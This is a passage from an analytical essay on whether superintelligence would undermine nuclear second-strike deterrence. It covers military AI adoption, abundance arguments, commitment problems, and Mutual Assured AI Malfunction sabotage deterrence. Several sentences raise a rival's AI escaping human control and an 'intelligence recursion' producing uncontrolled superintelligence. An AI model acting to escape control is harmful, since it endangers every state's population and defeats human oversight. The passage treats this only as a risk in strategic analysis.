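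Pimpale gives several reasons to expect a larger saving from AI. Part of the manufacturing cost is engineers' pay, and AI could do their work too. Many components are expensive because of the research and testing behind them. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. Military products also involve more paperwork, and staff with security clearances command higher wages. These reasons make a larger saving plausible, but star trackers are expensive mainly because companies make so few of them, so a state without advanced AI could also bring the price down by ordering thousands.

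He concedes that AI in 2026 is poor at the physical reasoning needed to design hardware, but expects laboratories to fix this once doing so is profitable. Recent results support this expectation. Scores on Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. But open-weight models were only about seven months behind, so the results also support the parity argument.

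With cheaper engineering, Pimpale's attacker could put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit and make its warheads accurate enough to destroy silos with very small explosions. He estimates that this accuracy could cut deaths in a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken leaders' moral reluctance to order one. A rival that foresaw this could build more missiles, but adding them would become increasingly expensive relative to the cost of countering them. It could propose a treaty, but the country ahead in AI would have little reason to sign, because arms control has worked only when both sides gave something up. The rival's remaining option would be to attack the leading country's AI program before the gap grew too large.

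The case that superintelligence undermines deterrence is strongest if one state gains a lead of years and keeps it. Pimpale accepts that a smaller lead makes a decisive advantage harder to achieve, and that maintaining the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier than maintaining a defence against retaliation. If China stays four to seven months behind and the leader needs two to five years to build its forces, China will have comparable AI for most of the construction period, though it would still need the factories and chips to use it.

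### Russia and the limits of buying time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* presents a sudden disarming strike as less of a threat than Pimpale does, but its long-run outlook is more pessimistic. It argues that deterrence survived the Cold War partly because new weapons arrived slowly enough for rivals to adjust. In the mid-1950s, the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. If the United States had possessed a full force of modern long-range missiles at that time, it would have been strongly tempted to strike. AI could advance military technology by decades within a short period. A nuclear arsenal would then protect a state only temporarily, and the state would have to use that time to develop its own AI.

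China can do this, but Russia, despite its many warheads, has no frontier AI developer. According to the essay, Russia could do the same only if another country, such as China, supplied it with chips and advanced models. Smaller nuclear states have fewer warheads to overwhelm a missile defence, and some depend heavily on a larger neighbour, as North Korea does on China for coal and food.

The parity argument therefore applies least to Russia among the major nuclear powers. India and Pakistan might stay level with each other although neither leads in AI, but Russia faces the United States. Pimpale expects Russia's armed forces to avoid foreign commercial AI for security reasons and to rely on open-source models several years behind the best. The current gap is a matter of months, which suggests that "several years" is too pessimistic about the models themselves. Russia would instead struggle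 to get enough chips to run them and to trust weights in which a foreign developer might have hidden a flaw. It would also depend on foreign companies continuing to release their models. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert says the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, and Russia has little influence over those economics.

Fearon replies that Russia may not need equal AI. He writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that there are many possible countermeasures to a threat from AGI "even for a state that does not have AGI". He relays a suggestion that Russia keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal, where no American submarine could follow them. Winter-Levy takes the same view. If they are right, parity is enough to preserve deterrence but not necessary.

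The dispute depends mainly on whether a defender with worse AI can still adapt in time, and less on how far apart the rivals' AI systems are. Fearon is persuasive about any single round of the competition, because Russia could see satellites and interceptors going up over several years and could move submarines or build decoys without superintelligence. He is less persuasive about many rounds, because the leader's AI would keep finding new weaknesses, some of which Russia might not know about. Fearon himself says that the speed and effectiveness of a state's response depend on its politics and organisation.

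Over decades, Russia's safety would depend on how much cheaper hiding is than finding. A tenfold fall in the seeker's costs would erase a ten-to-one cost advantage, as in Pimpale's example of missiles and interceptors. If a decoy or a covered road cost a hundredth of what an enemy must spend to see through it, the seeker would still have to spend ten dollars for every dollar Russia spent after the same fall.

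## The time militaries need to adopt new AI

A new way of finding or destroying nuclear weapons changes the balance between two states only once a military can use it. Engineers first have to build and test the equipment, factories have to produce it, and crews have to learn to operate it. Even if a superintelligence designed a perfect submarine detector tomorrow, its owner would need years to put enough detectors in the sea, and rivals would see the work and respond. On this argument, AI could advance greatly within months without making a disarming strike possible that soon.

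The argument assumes that the new capability is physical and that the rival uses the time well. It can hold even if AI progresses quickly and the rival has no good AI of its own.

### From a design to a weapon in service

Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, contrasts problems that a computer can solve more or less alone with those that require large numbers of people to change what they do. When AI solves a problem in biology, a new drug or vaccine may follow almost immediately. A brilliant idea for a drone swarm takes longer to become useful. People must set up factories and production processes, making "a thousand tiny policy decisions" along the way, and the armed forces must make thousands more before they can use the swarm in operations. The people making these decisions have different goals, and each knows things the others do not.

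The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in June 2025 that major American weapons programmes take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. The table divides 12 years among the steps needed for an imagined network of seabed sensors. The time assigned to each step and the time saved by AI are both invented.

| Step | What takes the time | Years without AI | Years with AI |
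|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineering and calculation | 4 | 0.1 |
| Approval | Budgets, contracts and security reviews | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Testing | Trials at sea in different seasons | 2 | 1.5 |
| Production | Building factories, then making and laying the sensors | 3 | 1.5 |
| Entry into service | Training, links to command systems, and doctrine (the rules for using the sensors in war) | 1.5 | 1 |
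| Total | | 12 | 4.6 |

In this example, AI makes the design work 40 times faster but the whole programme only about two and a half times faster. If design took no time and nothing else changed, the programme would still take eight years. Real programmes overlap some of these steps, which shortens the total time both with and without AI.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about the whole economy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing an AI method, developing products that use it, and the adoption and spread of those products. They expect the spread to take decades because organisations have to change how they work, and they expect it to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Their precedent is electricity, since factory owners gained little from electric motors for about forty years, until they rearranged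 their buildings and their workers' jobs to suit the motors.

This reasoning applies only partly to nuclear forces. The essay explicitly excludes military AI, and it predicts long delays because millions of firms would have to change. For a disarming strike, only one military would have to adopt the technology, and it has an enormous budget and can order its staff to change.

### How fast armed forces have moved

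Scharre (2026), of the think tank Center for a New American Security, thinks the Pentagon should adopt AI faster. He blames the delay on bureaucracy, slow purchasing and a military culture that resists uncomfortable change, and calls it a fallacy to blame policy or ethical worries. If he is right, a government could not remove the delay just by relaxing its rules on AI.

Spending on military AI is still small, but budgets are a poor guide to adoption because software costs far less than ships or missiles. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours in December 2025, AI takes up roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Klare 2026, *AI Goes to War*). Together the awards come to about a thousandth of a year's defence spending. Rodriguez also reports that Scharre sees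 the rivalry with China as a competition over which country's military culture can absorb the technology.

Some adoption has been quick. NATO took only six months to buy an AI-assisted command system from the American company Palantir after setting out what it needed, and announced the purchase in April 2025. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a chatbot service, GenAI.mil, to about three million military and civilian staff. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a more consequential use, in which the military missed a note that one target was a school.

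Hardware has come more slowly. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. The programme had hundreds by the deadline, according to press reports. The first stage of Golden Dome, the American missile shield, is not due until 2028.

A military can also install software that proposes thousands of targets much faster than it can train people to check them. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a career that had declined over two decades of counterterrorism. The Decoder reports that he could already barely find people to do it in 2017.

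One incident suggests that staff may also use AI before their organisation has worked out how to check the results. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN story by Lillis and Cohen (2026), says that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce an intelligence report, which falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military during the war with Iran in spring 2026, and the military made plans to intercept the ship. Mehta (2026) writes in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* that officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation.

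The story rests on four people who spoke to CNN, because the other outlets repeat CNN's account. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) overstates the evidence in its headline. CNN's sources describe a plan to intercept one ship, and nobody knows whether China would have responded with force. If the account is accurate, though, one analyst's use of AI set a military operation in motion in a single spring. That would be evidence that armed forces can adopt AI quickly, but not that they can do so with AI that works.

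There is much less evidence about nuclear forces. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that militaries are often conservative about new capabilities and that it is too early to measure how AI affects nuclear stability. The New Republic argues from government documents, contracts and commanders' statements that the AI used against Iran is now coming to the American nuclear arsenal. It is particularly concerned about "left of launch" operations, which try to disable an enemy's missiles before they take off. Contracts and statements show what the Pentagon wants, but the systems may arrive years later or not at all.

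### Software that rivals cannot see

Winter-Levy concedes a large exception to the argument from delay. He told 80,000 Hours that a state could, without its rivals noticing, get much better at analysing intelligence it already collects.

Most of the steps in the table are then unnecessary. The sensors already exist, so the attacker would not have to manufacture them or lay them at sea, and it would use the missiles it already has. It could install a new model on computers its analysts already use and test it on years of stored images. It would have to train perhaps a few hundred analysts and planners instead of a whole fleet, and none of this would be visible in satellite photographs.

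A Chinese company's claim gives some idea of how quickly militaries could adopt new AI, because the company says it needed only data that already existed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the firm, Jing'an, said it had located more than 100 American warships and dozens of military aircraft by cross-checking huge amounts of ship and flight data over a few days around the start of February 2026. American officials and former analysts doubted that Chinese firms could penetrate stealth communications, but found the rise of such companies concerning. Surface warships are also much easier to find than submarines or camouflaged trucks.

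Cyberattack is another route that needs no factories. According to Rodriguez, Scharre expects AI adoption to be fastest and most dangerous in cyberwarfare, because it avoids the logistics that slow physical war and already moves at machine speed. An attack on a rival's command network could therefore be ready long before a new fleet of underwater drones, although the attacker would still have to get into the network and stay there unnoticed.

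People would still need time to trust the software. Winter-Levy thinks that testing, new doctrine and bureaucratic change would take much longer than the breakthrough, especially when an error could destroy cities. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, Scharre says that a narrow algorithm that improves logistics needs little trust, whereas handing all of a country's forces to an AI needs a great deal. Software that finds launchers falls somewhere between the two. An analyst might use it after a week to decide which images to look at first, but a president would need far more confidence to order a nuclear strike on the locations it identified.

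Trust in a technology does not always grow with its reliability. Horowitz describes a cycle in which people first overrate a new technology and stop looking for its errors, then sometimes underrate it after it has improved. In the first phase, a government might act on launcher-finding software before it worked. There would then be no delay to protect the rival, and the government could attempt a disarming strike that failed and led to retaliation. In the second phase, the software might be good enough for a strike while leaders still did not trust it. For unseen software, the argument from delay therefore depends largely on doubt restraining leaders, and it fails when a leader is overconfident or afraid to wait.

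### Procurement in a hurry

AI might also shorten the steps after design. It could draft contracts, check designs against safety rules and replace some physical trials with simulations. If better simulation cut testing in the table to one year and automated factories cut production to six months, the programme would take 3.1 years instead of 4.6. That is near the lower end of the two to five years Pimpale allows for building the means of a disarming strike.

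Fear can speed up procurement even without AI. The US Navy began developing the Polaris missile in 1956 and had a submarine carrying 16 of them on patrol in November 1960. Governments in a race for superintelligence might feel similar urgency. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that militaries feel pressure to match a faster opponent even if the opponent's machines make bad decisions. He also notes that the Pentagon's recent AI strategy focuses on speed and that its leaders have been willing to disrupt the bureaucracy, but that its processes for checking AI's reliability have yet to catch up. The 12-year average describes ordinary peacetime purchasing, so it is a poor forecast of what a frightened government would do.

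Fearon considers some of the organisational limits as firm as physical law. He cites Arrow's theorem, which proves that no voting rule can combine people's conflicting rankings of three or more options while meeting a few modest conditions. But the theorem limits how well a group can choose, not how fast it can act, and it also applied to the organisations that built Polaris. It would also matter less if thousands of copies of one AI, all with the same goals, replaced departments that disagree. Fearon's point about information is stronger, because even a perfectly united team of AI systems would have to test a new sensor in the water to learn how it performs there.

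Slow institutions delay the defender as well as the attacker. The Soviet navy took years to protect its submarines from American tracking, and a modern government might be just as slow to believe that its launchers were exposed. If both sides took twice as long over everything, any period of vulnerability would also last twice as long. The argument from delay therefore works only where the attacker has more to do than the defender. This is usually the case when the attacker must build a sensor network and the defender can put up netting or send more submarines to sea. But if the attacker only has to install software the defender has not seen, the defender has more to do, because it must dig tunnels and buy decoys.

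A state can prepare before any breakthrough so that its military adopts new AI faster. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that governments should hire people who can apply their knowledge of AI to nuclear policy, and should search their nuclear systems for flaws that advanced AI could exploit. The Cipher Brief suggests that the decisive military advantage may go to the country that fields AI fastest across its forces. If so, a state whose laboratories trail by several months could still be ahead in practice.

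### Dates for AI and dates for weapons

Forecasts of very rapid AI progress may seem to leave no room for delay. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All of the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

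These forecasts are about when AI will gain certain capabilities, not when a military will have new weapons. If AI that can replace the best researchers arrived in mid-2027 and its owner then needed Pimpale's two to five years, the means for a disarming strike would be ready between mid-2029 and mid-2032. The same AI could shorten that period by improving factories and robots, but by how much is a separate question from how soon the AI arrives.

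Other forecasters who expect rapid progress also expect physical changes to come later than mental ones. Ren and Khoja give an 85 per cent chance that by the end of 2030 AI will be able to do almost all the computer-aided design work that people did in 2025. They give a 75 per cent chance that a team of robots will build a house without human help by the end of 2033, and their date for a billion general-purpose robots is 2035. The intervals between these dates are only a rough guide because the probabilities differ, but they suggest a lag of several years between designing things and building them in large numbers.

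A lag of several years would give Russia or China time to respond to a new sensor network or missile shield, though much less than the decades over which Cold War forces developed. It would give them almost no protection against software that searches intelligence already collected, because an armed force might be able to use such software within weeks of the AI's arrival.

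## Abundance and the payoff of a nuclear gamble

The abundance argument is that advanced AI would weaken the motive for a nuclear first strike. If AI makes every great power rich, a leader who orders one has more to lose if it fails and less to gain if it works. Because the argument is about motives, it could hold even if software exposed every enemy launcher and made a disarming strike technically possible.

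### Ten doublings and one more

Most people who make this argument are thinking of conflict in general rather than nuclear war. The engineer Eric Drexler set out the reasoning in his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He assumes that the value of resources to their owner grows with the logarithm of the amount, so each doubling adds the same value. Suppose two states each hold half of the world's resources. If the total grows by 50 per cent and one state takes nine-tenths of it, the other ends up 70 per cent poorer. If the total grows a thousandfold and one state again takes nine-tenths, the other ends up 200 times as rich as before.

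An equal split of the thousandfold gain gives each state about ten doublings. Taking everything would give the winner only one more, and the attempt could start a war in which it would lose the other ten. Drexler concludes that, given this risk, a state does better to aim for a division that looks reasonably fair to everyone. He calls the range of outcomes in which everyone gains greatly "Paretotopia", after the economists' term for a change that leaves nobody worse off.

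MacAskill and Moorhouse take a similar view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that a century's worth of technological progress would more than double average incomes, and AI and robot labour could raise them far higher, with perhaps thousands of assistants for each person. Leaders who knew this was coming might care more about increasing total wealth than about getting a slightly larger share of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that rising incomes have tended to make war less likely. However, the great powers went to war in 1914 even though they were richer than ever and traded heavily with one another.

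Oscar Delaney, a critic of MAIM, comes closer to applying the idea to nuclear weapons. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, he writes that if a country with superintelligence could guarantee that it would share its wealth and leave others alone, its rivals would find this very attractive compared with risking a nuclear war. He doubts that it could give such a guarantee.

Leaders also have to expect the abundance before it arrives. In a 2024 AI Prospects essay with the same title as his talk, Drexler says the prospect of AI could change incentives only if people understood it in advance. A president who expects growth of 2 or 3 per cent a year will see nothing unusual to lose.

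### When a strike pays

A simple rule shows how much abundance could matter. Let W be the value to a leader of a successful strike, S the value of waiting, and D the value of a failed strike, and let p be the chance of success. Striking is worth pW + (1 − p)D on average, so it beats waiting only if

p > (S − D)/(W − D).

Suppose W is 100 and D is 0. If waiting (S) is worth 50, the leader needs a better than 50 per cent chance of success to justify a strike. If shared abundance raises the value of waiting to 90, the chance must be better than 90 per cent. If the leader would gain more from trading with a rich and peaceful rival than from conquering it, S would exceed W, and even certain success would not justify a strike.

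Waiting is worth less if the rival might use its AI to dominate the leader's country. Suppose the chance of this is 50 per cent and the outcome is worth 10. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 50, and the required chance of success falls back to 50 per cent, the same as without abundance.

More generally, if the chance of domination is *q*, the required chance of success is 90 − 80*q* per cent. A 10 per cent chance of domination lowers the required chance only to 82 per cent, but a 75 per cent chance lowers it to 30 per cent. In the earlier example of 110 targets, the chance of complete success was 33 per cent. Those odds would deter a leader who put the chance of domination at 50 per cent, but not one who put it above about 71 per cent.

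Some leaders may also consider domination worse than a failed strike. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which expressed this view. If domination were worth −20 instead of 10, a 50 per cent chance of it would lower the required chance of success to 35 per cent.

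### What a failed strike would destroy

Raising S from 50 to 90 while leaving W and D unchanged assumes the conclusion, because growth would also make victory (W) more valuable and might leave more standing after a defeat (D). Drexler's logarithms allow a fairer test.

Suppose that either of two equal states could double its resources with a successful strike, but that a failed strike would leave the attacker with one thirty-second of its economy. If each doubling of resources is worth 1, then without growth waiting is worth 0, success 1 and failure −5, so the attacker needs a chance of success above 5/6, or 83 per cent. With thousandfold growth, or about ten doublings, waiting is worth 10 and success 11. If retaliation still reduced the attacker to one thirty-second of today's economy, failure would again be worth −5, and the required chance would rise to 15/16, or 94 per cent. But if one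 thirty-second of the enlarged economy survived, failure would be worth 5, and the required chance would stay at 83 per cent.

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a more cautious leader. Relative risk aversion measures how strongly people dislike gambling a given percentage of their wealth. Drexler's logarithms imply a value of 1, but MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the value for most people is usually higher. US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4.

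| | Required chance of success, risk aversion 1 | Required chance of success, risk aversion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 83% | 93% |
| Thousandfold growth, and failure leaves 1/32 of today's economy | 94% | 99.6% |
| Thousandfold growth, and failure leaves 1/32 of the enlarged economy | 83% | 93% |

Wealth alone therefore does not make this kind of leader more careful. Abundance encourages caution only if a failed strike would destroy something that growth does not replace. Lives are the clearest case, because nobody can enjoy wealth after dying. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that as people grow richer, they become much more willing to pay to extend their lives. A leader who expected to die in the retaliation would be close to the middle row.

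A leader with a deep bunker and robot factories scattered across a continent could expect to survive and rebuild quickly, and so would be closer to the bottom row. The abundance argument is weakest for a leader who cares little about civilians, because the machines that create the wealth would also make destroyed cities easier to rebuild.

### Promises that the winner can break

Abundance must also reach the country that is behind in AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the gains could go to only a few. Two rivals with roughly equal AI can each grow rich independently, without a promise from the other. But if one pulls far ahead, the other's prosperity depends on its rival's generosity.

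They suggest that the United States and China could settle this in advance by agreeing that whoever won the race to superintelligence would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. But the offer is attractive only while neither side knows who will win. Once one side has won, it no longer has an incentive to share.

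Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In a 1995 article, "Rationalist Explanations for War", Fearon made it one of the two main explanations of war between rational states. Delaney summarises the article and applies it to superintelligence. War destroys wealth, so two rational states should normally both prefer a settlement that reflects their chances of winning. Delaney imagines a state, Strongland, with an 80 per cent chance of defeating its rival, Weakville.

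Suppose Strongland and Weakville are disputing a prize worth 100, and a war would do 15 worth of damage to each side. Strongland can expect 65 from fighting (80 minus 15) and Weakville 5 (20 minus 15), so an 80–20 split would be better for both. Now suppose that Strongland will have superintelligence next year and will then be certain to win. It can promise Weakville 20 today, but next year it could take everything. If Weakville expects to end up with nothing, it is better off fighting now for an expected 5, even though both sides would prefer a settlement that lasted.

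Fearon's other main explanation is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reason to exaggerate it. Delaney's example is Soviet aircraft that reportedly flew over a parade, circled back beyond the horizon and flew over again to make the air force look bigger. He argues that AI makes this problem worse because satellite images can show how many data centres a state has, but not which models are running inside them. A state may therefore overestimate its rival's progress and conclude that it must act at once.

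The severity of the commitment problem depends partly on whether nuclear deterrence survives. Delaney thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone is more than 50 per cent likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, after which nobody could hold it to its treaties. A reader who had studied the question put the chance below 10 per cent, partly because superintelligence would probably not fully undermine a second strike. If such an advantage always led to domination, the rule above would require a 50 per cent chance of success if the chance of gaining the advantage were 50 per cent, and an 82 per cent chance of success if it were 10 per cent.

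The abundance argument is therefore partly circular as a defence of the survival thesis. It is meant to explain why leaders would not attack even if they could disarm a rival, but a rival that could be disarmed has the least reason to believe it will receive a share of the wealth. A secure second strike would make some promises more believable, because the weaker state could still punish an invasion. It would do much less to enforce the sharing of wealth, because no government could credibly threaten nuclear war over a share it had not received.

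New technology might make promises easier to trust. Delaney suggests lie detection good enough to show whether leaders mean to keep a treaty, or a superintelligence that refuses to help its own country disempower others. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention surveillance that could verify an agreement without exposing other secrets. Each of these would have to work before one country pulled ahead. A rival would also need proof that the winner could not later retrain its AI to drop the refusal, and the winner would probably be better at AI than the inspectors.

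### Land, status and power

Some of what states fight over does not grow with the economy. Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues in *The Mirage of Abundance* (*Journal of Social Philosophy*) that AI cannot end scarcity, and that this matters for the risks from AI. Rendall and colleagues think that scarcity "might largely disappear as a source of conflict", and cite his article as the opposing view.

Economists have their own reasons for expecting scarcity to last. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) defines a good as scarce if its price is above zero, so people must still choose between uses for it. By that definition, scarcity will always remain. For example, space on earth is fixed, so its value is likely to rise as the economy grows and other things become easier to produce.

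Scarcity in this sense is compatible with peace, since land has a price in every peaceful country. The abundance argument requires only that the gains from a war shrink relative to the losses, which could happen even if nothing became free. The point about land is a stronger objection. Drexler predicted that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would come to look absurd, and he may be right about oil and fish. But growth cannot produce another Taiwan, and China's claim to the island has never been mainly about its resources.

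Status is even harder to make abundant, because one country can rise in rank only if another falls. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will pursue status more as AI meets their other needs. Drexler argues that growth can eliminate poverty without changing anyone's rank. In his example, billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the world's poor have only orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy those who want to keep their rank, but not a government that wants to raise its own.

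Military power is also relative. If two equally rich rivals both grow a thousandfold, each faces an enemy a thousand times richer. If one of them grows only five hundredfold, both are still much richer than before, but the slower one's share of their combined wealth falls from half to a third. Rendall and colleagues point out that analysts since Thucydides have regarded such uneven growth as a cause of war.

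The decision rule can include these motives. Suppose a leader weighs wealth and rank equally, and waiting is worth 90 in wealth but only 50 in rank. Waiting is then worth 70 overall, and the chance of success needed to justify the gamble falls from 90 to 70 per cent. Abundance would make no difference to a leader who cares only about rank.

### Why disaster might deter a strike but not an AI race

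In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the finance researcher David Tan argues that a larger disaster does not always make a gamble less attractive. He compares a nuclear first strike with a race to deploy AGI. A state that waits in a nuclear standoff survives, but a state that waits in Tan's AGI race lets its rival deploy first, and if the rival's AI escapes human control, the catastrophe strikes both countries.

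Suppose a state gains 100 from winning the prize and loses 1 by acting, and each state loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. The chance of success is 60 per cent, where success means that the AGI is safe or that the first strike disarms the enemy. The state that comes second in the AGI race gets nothing.

| | Act first | Hold back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI race | 60 − 400 − 1 = −341 | −400 | Deploy |
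| Nuclear first strike | 60 − 400 − 1 = −341 | 0 | Wait |

Deploying AGI has a large expected loss, but being second is worse by 59. If the loss from catastrophe were 10,000 instead of 1,000, both figures in the top row would fall by 3,600 and the gap would still be 59. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. He calls the conditions in which states deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", which widens as the potential catastrophe gets worse. In the nuclear case, the loss from catastrophe does not cancel. If the prize is V, the loss from acting is I and the loss from catastrophe is C, a strike has a positive expected payoff only if its chance of success exceeds (C + I)/(V + C). This threshold is 91 per cent here and rises with C. The formula is the earlier rule with the value of waiting set at zero.

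The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the first state does not, so Tan's model has no outcome in which both hold back. Tan defends this assumption as a description of a race already under way. He contrasts his model with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides can still choose whether to race, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan also assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely, including militarily. If nuclear deterrence survives superintelligence, the loser keeps its independence, and states have less reason to fear coming second.

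In Tan's model, abundance makes states more inclined to race, whereas Drexler expects it to make them less so. Tan assumes that states are risk-neutral, meaning that they value each extra unit of wealth equally, however much they already have, so a bigger prize gives them more reason to race. Sharing the prize would help, but in Tan's example the loser would need 49.9 per cent of it before the two states waited as long as a planner who cared about both would want. Drexler can accept a much less equal division because he assumes that extra wealth matters less to those who already have plenty.

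A race to AGI could also make a nuclear strike harder to deter, because waiting would no longer be safe. Suppose the earlier case, where waiting is worth 90 and a successful strike 100, also includes a 30 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe that leaves everyone with 0. If the attacker's own AI project is just as dangerous as its rival's, the values fall to 63 and 70, and a strike still needs a 90 per cent chance of success to match waiting. If only the rival's project is dangerous and a successful strike would stop it, waiting is worth 63 but a successful strike is still worth 100, so the required chance falls to 63 per cent. A leader who trusts his own scientists but not the enemy's therefore has more reason to attack, although sabotage would be a less dangerous way to stop the enemy's project.

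Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But they think either might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

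### What the American monopoly proves

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy did not cite abundance when explaining this restraint to 80,000 Hours, but the American position fits the argument well. The country had emerged from the Second World War with roughly half of the world's industrial output and little damage at home, so it had much to gain by waiting.

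The case shows that a government can hold a decisive weapon for four years without using it against its main rival, but it is much weaker evidence that abundance was the reason. The American stockpile was small, at about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and a nuclear attack would not have stopped the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. American intelligence also expected the Soviet bomb several years later than it came, so leaders felt no pressure to act before the monopoly ended. In terms of the rule, success was doubtful and waiting seemed safe. A state that expected its rival to have superintelligence within months would have much less reason to think waiting was safe.

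The American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. In 1946 the United States had proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy. The plan failed because of a commitment problem. The Americans wanted inspections in place before they gave up their weapons, and the Soviet government wanted the weapons gone first.

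Soviet leaders put scarce resources into building a bomb while much of their country was still in ruins, despite American restraint. A state that falls behind in AI may react the same way, even if its rival's intentions are peaceful, because it cannot know whether its rival's restraint will last.

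## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and its dependence on nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (who then ran the data company Scale AI) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025. Under MAIM, states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Soviet leaders responded to the American nuclear monopoly by building their own bomb. A state that falls behind in AI may be unable to catch up in the same way, but it could try to stop its rival's project before the project succeeds.

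### What provokes sabotage and how far it goes

"Superintelligence Strategy" presents MAIM partly as a description of how states will behave anyway. It predicts that any great power that sees a rival about to gain sole control of superintelligence will try to stop it. It also recommends MAIM, arguing that states can make this reaction more predictable and less dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the activity most worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. A recursion could give one state a strategic monopoly that overturns the nuclear balance. It could also produce a superintelligence that nobody controls, which would threaten the state's allies as much as its enemies.

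The threatened response escalates from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think would probably be unnecessary. At the highest level, a state could threaten things unrelated to AI and climb the escalation ladders that already exist between great powers.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that leading AI projects are easy to disrupt. These projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to easily put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Protecting all of this would take time and effort that a state in a race would rather spend on its AI.

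To keep MAIM stable, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to say in advance which projects would provoke which responses, tie those responses to specific national interests and keep discussing where the limits lie. They also want states to avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals take it as preparation for a bid for dominance. States could later add inspections and ways to verify where advanced chips are. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would hold off a destabilising superintelligence for some years, until governments can agree on something easier to verify.

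### Why losing a project may not be enough

Nuclear deterrence works by punishment, the threat that an attacker will lose its own cities. MAIM works mainly by denial, meaning that a state gives up a project because it expects the project to fail. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not depend on retaliation, or even on the target knowing who attacked it.

A simple game can show a weakness in denial. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out how supporters of an AI race see the payoffs. If neither state races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. The paper uses these numbers only to rank the outcomes, but treating them as real payoffs shows what sabotage would have to achieve.

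Suppose the rival sabotages the racer instead of racing, and the sabotage succeeds with probability *s*. If a sabotaged racer returns to a payoff of 3, racing is worth 4(1 − *s*) + 3*s*, or 4 − *s*. This is never less than 3, so the racer loses nothing by trying. If sabotage leaves it with 2.5, the threat deters it only when *s* is above two-thirds. If sabotage leaves it with 1, the threat deters it when *s* is above one-third.

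Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised this objection in a commentary on the proposal, pointing out that a state loses about as much by halting its own AI programme as by having a rival destroy it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, made a similar argument.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the racer would lose more than just its programme. It would have to pay for protection even if no attack came, and it might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid provoking one. If it ignored repeated warnings, it would also reveal its intentions, and its rivals could then "justifiably consider sober next steps". The cost of protection might lower the racer's payoff from 3 to 2.5. Lowering it to 1 would probably require those next steps, which would risk war between great powers. MAIM therefore depends more on nuclear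 weapons the more it relies on punishment.

### Three ways MAIM depends on nuclear weapons

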